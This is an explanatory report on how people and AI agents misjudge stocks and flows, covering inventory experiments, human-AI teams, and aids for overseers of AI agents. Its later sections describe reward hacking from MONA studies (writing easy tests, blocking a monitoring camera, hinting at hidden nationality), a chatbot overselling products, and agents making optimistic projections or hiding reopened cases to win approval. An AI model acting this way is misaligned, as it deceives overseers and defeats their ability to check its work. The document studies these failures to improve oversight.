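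*Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?* (Strohhecker and Leyer, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people and ChatGPT agents acted as production managers. Material passed through two stocks before becoming finished output. Each day for 25 days, the manager chose how much material to start, to bring the output rate to a target. The agents did better than the people, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule based on Little's Law.

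By Little's Law, the average number of items in a process equals the rate at which they pass through multiplied by the average time each one spends there. If a factory should finish 20 units a day and each takes five days, it needs 100 units in progress. A manager who finds only 60 has to start more than 20 a day until there are 100, and then return to 20. Someone who always starts 20 a day because the target is 20 treats the inflow as if it were the output. People do this task poorly, so a tool can outperform them without being good at it. Strohhecker and Leyer suggest that specialised tools may be better than general-purpose agents.

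Agents can also make supply chains less efficient. *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* used agents built on DeepSeek and ChatGPT models to run simulated supply chains. The agents could act short-sightedly and in their own interest, which made the inefficiencies worse. Sharing information among them reduced the harm. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models simple, long-running control tasks. They report systematic failures resembling runaway optimisation, in which a system keeps pursuing one objective at the expense of everything else. An agent that managed a warehouse this way might keep ordering long after it had enough stock.

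### Combining formulas, language models and people

A language model doesn't have to do the calculation alone. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested combinations of a standard ordering formula, a language model and a person. In their problems, the stock follows the usual rule, except that a shop can't sell what it doesn't have:

Next inventory = max(0, current inventory + deliveries − demand)

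The decision maker earns a profit on each sale and pays to store whatever is left over. Deliveries can take several periods, and some orders never arrive. The formula estimates demand from past sales and sets an inventory target that accounts for the expected delivery time and the cost of having too much or too little stock.

Baek and colleagues built 1,320 problems from artificial and real sales data and tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini on them. More capable models have come out since, so these results probably understate what current agents can do. The scores below are for Gemini 3 Flash, and higher scores mean more profit.

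| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 |
| Model estimates demand, formula sets the order | 0.501 |
| Formula recommends an order, model decides | 0.538 |

When the model made the decision using the formula's recommendation, the score was 21% higher than with the formula alone. The formula was precise when conditions were stable and deliveries took a long time. The models sometimes lost track of goods still on the way and sometimes mistook random variation for a change in demand. They were better at detecting real changes, using product knowledge, such as when people buy swimwear, and identifying orders that would never arrive.

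A calculated stock can be wrong because it counts on a future flow that never arrives, such as a lost order. Suppose a shop wants 100 units in stock or on the way, has 20 on the shelf and is waiting for 50. A simple formula would order 30. If the 50 units are lost but remain in the records, the shop will really have only 50 in stock or on the way after this order, and every later order will fall short for the same reason until someone notices that the delivery is overdue and corrects the total.

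Baek and colleagues ran a classroom experiment to find out what people add. Each of the 69 participants played three problems, with a different, randomly assigned arrangement for each.

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula recommends, model decides | 0.482 |
| Formula recommends, person decides | 0.466 |
| Model recommends with the formula's help, person decides | 0.534 |
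| Model decides with the formula's help, person gives occasional guidance | 0.464 |

People who made the final decision with the model's advice did better than the model alone, and better than people who had only the formula. This is unusual, because a review of earlier experiments cited by Baek and colleagues found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. People helped when the model misread a situation, for example by missing a lost order. They may help most when they have a substantial reason to disagree. In an earlier study of four supply-chain companies, also cited by Baek and colleagues, small human adjustments to computer forecasts tended to make them less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them.

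The average score could rise just because weak players copied the model and strong ones ignored it, even if nobody beat both the model and their own unaided score. Baek and colleagues estimated how many people did beat both by comparing the distribution of scores with and without the model's advice. Suppose 70% of people with the advice beat some score that the model can't reach on its own, but only 30% of people without it do. The advice must then have lifted at least 40% of people above that score. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of participants beat both, depending on the problem.

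According to the abstract, the teams outperformed people who worked alone, but those people also saw the formula's recommendation. The experiment therefore measures what a language model adds for someone who already has a calculated recommendation, not the full benefit of a decision aid.

In the last arrangement in the table, the model decided every order, and participants could give strategic guidance every four periods. This arrangement scored well below the 0.534 that participants reached when they made each decision themselves, and no better than the model alone. Participants giving guidance could not correct an order before it went out, and an error might affect several orders before they could next comment.

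## Helping people judge the cumulative effects of an AI agent's actions

Managers use decision aids to choose what to order, while a person overseeing an AI agent judges actions the agent has proposed or completed, often before their effects have built up. An overseer who misjudges how a backlog or debt will grow may approve a harmful action. If developers then train the agent on that approval, the agent learns to take such actions more often.

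No published experiment seems to have tested whether overseers of AI agents make the accumulation error, or whether any aid prevents it. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people judged business plans, remedies, an agent's route across a map or the accuracy of AI answers. Any advice about aids for overseers is an inference from those studies and from research on ordinary stock problems.

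### Training an agent on an overseer's foresight

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding some of its actions, so that it takes similar ones more often. The agent normally learns to maximise its total reward over a whole task, so it may take an early step that earns little but sets up a large reward later. If the reward doesn't quite measure what the developers want, the agent may learn to earn a high reward in a way they would reject, which is called reward hacking.

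Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to prevent reward hacks that take several steps. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises this sum:

Reward for the step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The optimization is myopic because it ignores rewards from later steps, while the approval is non-myopic because the overseer looks ahead on the agent's behalf. The overseer must not base the approval on what the action actually led to, since the agent could then once again benefit from setting up later steps.

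In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the first model learned to write tests so simple that a poor program could pass them. With MONA, the model was not rewarded for writing tests that its program later passed, so training did not encourage easy tests. Its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

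With this protection, the agent learns to plan only as well as the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy when approval is perfect. But an overseer who wrongly expects a backlog to shrink will reward the actions that make it grow, and the later backlog can't correct the approval because MONA excludes it from training. The developers could still notice the problem when they test the finished agent. Ordinary training on the measured backlog would avoid this mistake, but might teach the agent to hide cases.

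None of the MONA experiments tested human judgement. Language models supplied the ratings in the coding experiment and in another about loan applications. The third was a small grid game in which the agent had to push one box into a hole, but could earn a second reward by blocking the camera that watched it. The researchers used a calculated value for each move as the approval, and added random noise to imitate poor foresight. The noise made the agent less reliable, but they still found settings in which it did the task well without cheating.

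Random noise simulates stock-flow failure poorly because it makes the overseer overrate some actions and underrate others. An overseer who relies on the correlation heuristic would tend to err in one direction, overrating actions that bring a quick improvement but cause a later buildup.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact approval in the grid game with scores from simple statistical models. In the best run with these scores, the agent never cheated, whereas under ordinary training it cheated 91.5% of the time. But it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. The training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and an agent that can hardly do the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath used no human overseers and left more realistic errors, including ones that tend to occur together,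 for future work.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for future agents whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and they don't recommend it for current ones. The same human error could affect simpler kinds of oversight today, such as approving an agent's plan before it starts work.

### A backlog that shrinks and then grows

In an invented example, a company has 200 open complaints and receives 100 new ones a week, and an AI agent handles them. Under policy A, the agent closes 115 complaints a week, but some customers reopen theirs because the agent has not solved the problem. They reopen none in week 1, 5 in week 2, 10 in week 3 and so on. Under policy B, the agent works more carefully and closes 105 complaints a week, and customers reopen none.

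The backlog is a stock. New and reopened cases flow in, and closed cases flow out. Policy B's net flow is always −5. Policy A's net flow in week n is 100 + 5(n − 1) − 115, which simplifies to 5n − 20.

| Week | Reopened under A | Net flow under A | Backlog under A | Backlog under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −15 | 185 | 195 |
| 2 | 5 | −10 | 175 | 190 |
| 3 | 10 | −5 | 170 | 185 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 170 | 180 |
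| 5 | 20 | +5 | 175 | 175 |
| 6 | 25 | +10 | 185 | 170 |
| 7 | 30 | +15 | 200 | 165 |
| 8 | 35 | +20 | 220 | 160 |
| 9 | 40 | +25 | 245 | 155 |
| 10 | 45 | +30 | 275 | 150 |

The backlogs are equal after week 5. After week 10, policy A has left 125 more open cases than policy B, although the agent closed more cases under A every week.

An overseer who sees only the closures will prefer A throughout. This would be stock-flow failure only if the overseer also saw the reopened cases and still assumed that more closures must mean a smaller backlog. Without knowing about those cases, nobody could work out the backlog.

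Suppose the overseer has to choose a policy at the end of week 3. The answer depends on what the screen shows:

| Display at the end of week 3 | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy on this display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases closed that week | 115 | 105 | A |
| Net flow that week | −5 | −5 | Neither |
| Current backlog | 170 | 185 | A |
| Backlog in week 10 if the flows stay as they are | 135 | 150 | A |
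| Backlog in week 10 if reopened cases keep rising by 5 a week | 275 | 150 | B |

Only the last display favours the policy that turns out better. The current backlog is correct, but it is smaller under A because of A's good start. The net flow gives an earlier warning, because it reaches zero under A in week 4, while A's backlog is still smaller than B's. An overseer who saw the net flow move from −15 to −10 to −5 over several weeks could guess where it was heading.

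The two projections use the same records and correct arithmetic, and differ only in their assumptions about reopened cases. The horizon matters as much as the assumption, because a projection that stopped at week 4 would favour A by 170 to 180, even with the rising trend. The trend also cannot continue forever, because by week 24 customers would be reopening as many cases as the agent closed. Someone has to find out why customers come back before choosing an assumption.

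In MONA, the overseer would have to make this judgement before the agent's own record could show whether it was right. Suppose the agent chooses a policy in a single step, and the immediate reward is one point for each case closed in the first week. Policy A earns 115 points and B earns 105. The agent will learn B only if the overseer's approval adds over 10 points more to B than to A. To give B that much more approval, the overseer must expect the reopened cases and realise how they add up.

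Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately. Smaller steps make a single harmful action easier to spot, but they could make a gradual buildup easier to miss. For example, an overseer who approves case closures one at a time sees individual cases that may or may not come back, but not the total backlog.

### Diagrams and causal explanations

Drawing reopened cases is one way to make an overseer think about them. A stock-and-flow diagram of the example would show them as an arrow from closed cases back to open ones, while an overseer might overlook them in a spreadsheet.

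*From Spreadsheet to Structural Critique*, a classroom experiment, tested whether such a diagram improves people's criticism of a plan. The participants were 92 graduate students in an introductory system dynamics course. Each evaluated the financial projections of one of two start-up companies, shown either as a spreadsheet or as a stock-and-flow model in the modelling program Vensim, and all answered the same open-ended questions. The scoring separated structural criticism, such as pointing out a missing feedback loop, from criticism of the numbers, such as doubting an assumed growth rate.

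The diagram did not improve structural criticism. Students who had it scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than those with the spreadsheet (p = .31). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 lower to 0.2 higher, so a large benefit is unlikely. But students with the diagram scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on criticising the numbers (p = .009). They may have found it easier to judge a number when they could see which flow it controlled. However, the results for the two companies were in opposite directions, so the content of the cases may have affected the results.

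These students were learning to read such diagrams, so overseers with no training would probably benefit less from one. But the experiment measured the quality of people's comments and didn't test whether they could tell which company would end up with more money. A diagram might help someone predict a stock without improving their written criticism.

An overseer also has to tell a lasting solution from one that only removes the visible problem, such as closing a complaint without solving it. *Treating symptoms or root causes* (Müller, 2026) tested whether people make this distinction better when they know how each remedy works. The 47 participants, who knew nothing about trimming horses' hooves, chose among six remedies for each of five hoof problems. For an infected crack, for example, one remedy disinfected the crack, and others corrected the uneven growth that caused it.

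Each participant received a different amount of information for each problem, from just the names of the remedies to a full diagram of causes and effects. The table shows which remedy they chose as best.

| Information about the remedies | Treats only the symptom | Treats a cause near the problem | Treats an earlier, more distant cause | Useless or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 53% | 32% | 4% | 11% |
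| Whether each one helps or harms | 38% | 60% | 2% | 0% |
| The main mechanism | 47% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| Each step of the mechanism | 47% | 34% | 19% | 0% |
| Each step, within a wider diagram | 47% | 30% | 23% | 0% |

Any information about effects stopped people from choosing useless or harmful remedies. More detail made them more willing to treat a distant cause, but those choices mostly replaced remedies for nearer causes. Nearly half preferred to treat the symptom even with the fullest explanation.

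Müller suggests that some people did not notice that a remedy treated only symptoms, and that a remedy with a short causal chain may have seemed more certain to work. Some participants said they had picked the single-step remedy for that reason. Others may have thought, reasonably, that an infection needs disinfecting whatever else one does. Experts would probably have chosen differently.

An overseer who learns that hasty closures cause cases to reopen might similarly accept the explanation and still prefer policy A, because its closures are certain and immediate. Müller's diagrams showed what affected what, but not by how much. A projection would also show that the difference reaches 125 cases by week 10, which may be harder to dismiss. Nobody has compared diagrams with projections for this purpose.

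### Showing evaluators what an action leads to

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test with people who judge an agent's behaviour over several steps. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Participants saw two short routes a delivery vehicle had taken across a map and said which they preferred. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

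People can judge such a route by adding up the points earned so far, or by also considering how well placed the vehicle is to earn more. A vehicle that collects several coins while driving away from its destination looks good on the first measure and bad on the second. Counting only the points earned resembles judging the complaints agent by its closures, while considering the vehicle's position as well requires the kind of foresight that MONA needs.

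Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people toward one measure or the other:

- They displayed the calculated measure next to each route, without telling people to use it. Across 124 people, judgements moved toward whichever measure was on the screen.
- They taught people to calculate the measure, with examples and feedback. This worked for both measures when people went on to judge routes on the same kind of map.
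- They reworded the question. This helped in some settings but not in others.

They also tested whether the teaching carried over to a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth under different scoring rules. People who had learned to add up points kept doing so, but those who had learned to consider future points did no better than people without the lesson. The researchers suspect that the harder lesson, followed by new rules, tired people out, which is plausible because those participants reported more trouble staying focused.

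This fits research on stocks, where courses improved answers to familiar problems but have shown little transfer to new ones, while displaying a calculation helped people who may not have understood it. The evidence is limited, however. The teaching experiments used about ten people per group, and the statistical tests treated each person's 50 or so judgements as independent observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The displayed measure also relied on a program that had the exact future value of every position on the map, and nobody has such values for customers and complaints.

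Showing people the outcome can change their judgement substantially. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people shopped with the help of one of two chatbots and rated it from 1 to 5, then rated it again after learning whether a product they had bought met their needs. The rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell from 3.74 to 2.65, and 64% of its users regretted their decision. The rating of the chatbot trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, and 23% of its users regretted theirs.

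The first chatbot had learned to make products sound better than they were. Liang and colleagues therefore propose simulating what happens after a conversation and showing the results to evaluators before they give feedback. They used language models as the evaluators in training, so the study doesn't show that human evaluators would use simulated outcomes well. The study also involved single purchases, with nothing building up over time.

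Farquhar and colleagues object to feedback based on outcomes, even simulated ones. In their loan experiment, an agent had to remove an applicant's nationality from an application before deciding on it. When the researchers based the feedback on what a fixed copy of the model then decided, the agent learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of its summary, and the copy picked up the hint. Farquhar and colleagues worry that an agent will exploit whatever process produces the outcome, whereas Liang and colleagues worry about it misleading a person who has to guess the outcome.

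For a backlog, a simple projection may avoid much of both problems. The overseer would choose the assumptions about new and reopened cases, and a program would only add up the flows. The agent would have no simulated copy of itself to influence, but it could still gain by persuading the overseer to choose favourable assumptions.

### When the agent supplies the projection

The easiest way to get a projection is to ask the agent, which already has the plan. Suppose the agent proposes to continue policy A after week 2, when customers have reopened 5 cases. If it assumes that they will keep reopening 5 a week, as it might, it would project that the backlog will fall by 10 a week, from 175 to 95 in week 10, which looks much better than B's 150. The backlog under A would actually reach 275. The agent's arithmetic would be correct, and its only mistake would be the reasonable-sounding assumption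 that the rate of reopening stays constant.

This could be an honest mistake, because language models are themselves unreliable at controlling stocks. But training can also favour such mistakes. If the agent makes different assumptions on different occasions, and overseers approve more often when the projected backlog is low, the agent will learn to make optimistic assumptions, even without intending to deceive anyone. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not remove this incentive, because influencing the overseer takes only one step. They warn that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer approves it can make such reward hacking more likely.

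*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how the problem could reinforce itself. A tired overseer accepts explanations that read well, and training on those approvals produces more explanations like them. An agent that can predict what an overseer won't check could also choose its plan, explanation or timing accordingly. The paper argues that this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

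Experiments on AI assistance show that people follow wrong advice even when nobody has trained the assistant to win their approval. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in AI-written sentences with different kinds of help from an AI assistant. On the sentences the assistant was least sure about, people were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw only the assistant's search results and selected quotations. Compared with people who had no help, those who saw only this evidence did better when the assistant's own verdict was correct and no worse when it was wrong.

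Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was correct, but when it was wrong, people did worse than they would have alone. Overall, there was no reliable gain. Once raters had more practice, even the quotations stopped helping, and showing them everything, including the assistant's confidence, lowered their accuracy.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance on questions where the AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's suggested answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but did not reliably improve it when the model was wrong. People adopted the model's wrong answers more than half the time.

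These results suggest giving overseers the evidence and leaving the verdict to them. But while a person checking a fact usually knows how to use a relevant quotation, many people who see both the inflow and the outflow still can't work out the stock. They need the stock calculated for them, and a program separate from the agent is a safer source for that calculation than the agent itself.

Even a separate program needs accurate records. If the agent decides which cases count as reopened, it can label them as new complaints or leave them out. Paying a forecaster for accurate predictions would not necessarily expose this. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders in a prediction market might foresee that an agent will score well by cheating, but the market would show only the high score. Similarly, a forecaster could correctly predict a small recorded backlog because the agent is hiding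 cases. Someone would have to count a sample of unresolved complaints directly.

### Choosing aids for overseers

A projection from a separate program looks like the most promising aid, because it can help an overseer who doesn't understand accumulation. The overseers should set the program's horizon before they see any plans, so that nobody can choose one that makes a particular policy look better. The program could also show the result under two assumptions. In week 3 of the example, the overseer would see that policy A leads to 135 open cases if reopenings stay level and 275 if they keep rising. The gap would draw attention to how many customers will come back, which is the deciding question.

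The projection should appear next to all the flows, including the reopened cases. An overseer who sees only the final figure can't tell whether the program has left something out. A net flow figure is easy to add and would have revealed the trouble in week 4, but no experiment has tested whether people read it correctly. A diagram may help explain where the cases come from, though the start-up experiment gives little reason to expect it to work alone.

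Training probably works better as a supplement to projections than as a replacement for them. A short lesson could teach overseers to ask which flow is larger and whether the gap is growing, which would help them question a projection. Because there is only weak evidence that such training transfers to other problems, the lesson should use the same kind of backlog, debt or queue that overseers will judge.

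Overseers could also write down their own forecast before they see the program's. In an earlier experiment, prompting people to forecast helped them compare two running totals. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less blindly on AI advice when they had to make their own decision first. Many overseers would forecast badly, but a large gap between their figure and the program's would give them a reason to recheck the flows.

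Each of these aids takes time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five of an agent's actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second may be no safer, because the routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one would need, and tired reviewers start to approve everything. Reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

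To save the overseer's attention, a program could check every plan and alert the overseer only when one choice looks better on its flows and another looks better on its projected stock. In the example, it would not flag policy B, but after week 3 it could warn that policy A closes more cases and may still end with the larger backlog. The overseer could then spend a few minutes finding out why customers are reopening their complaints. The program would miss problems in any stock that nobody had thought to track, so before the agent starts work, somebody would still have to decide what could build up.

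Researchers could test much of this with the complaints example. They could randomly assign people to see closures, both flows, the net flow or a projection, and ask them to choose a policy. They could give another group an optimistic projection from the agent and measure how many people notice its assumption about reopened cases. They could then use a second problem, such as a maintenance backlog or a budget, to test whether people had learned to judge a stock without the aid.
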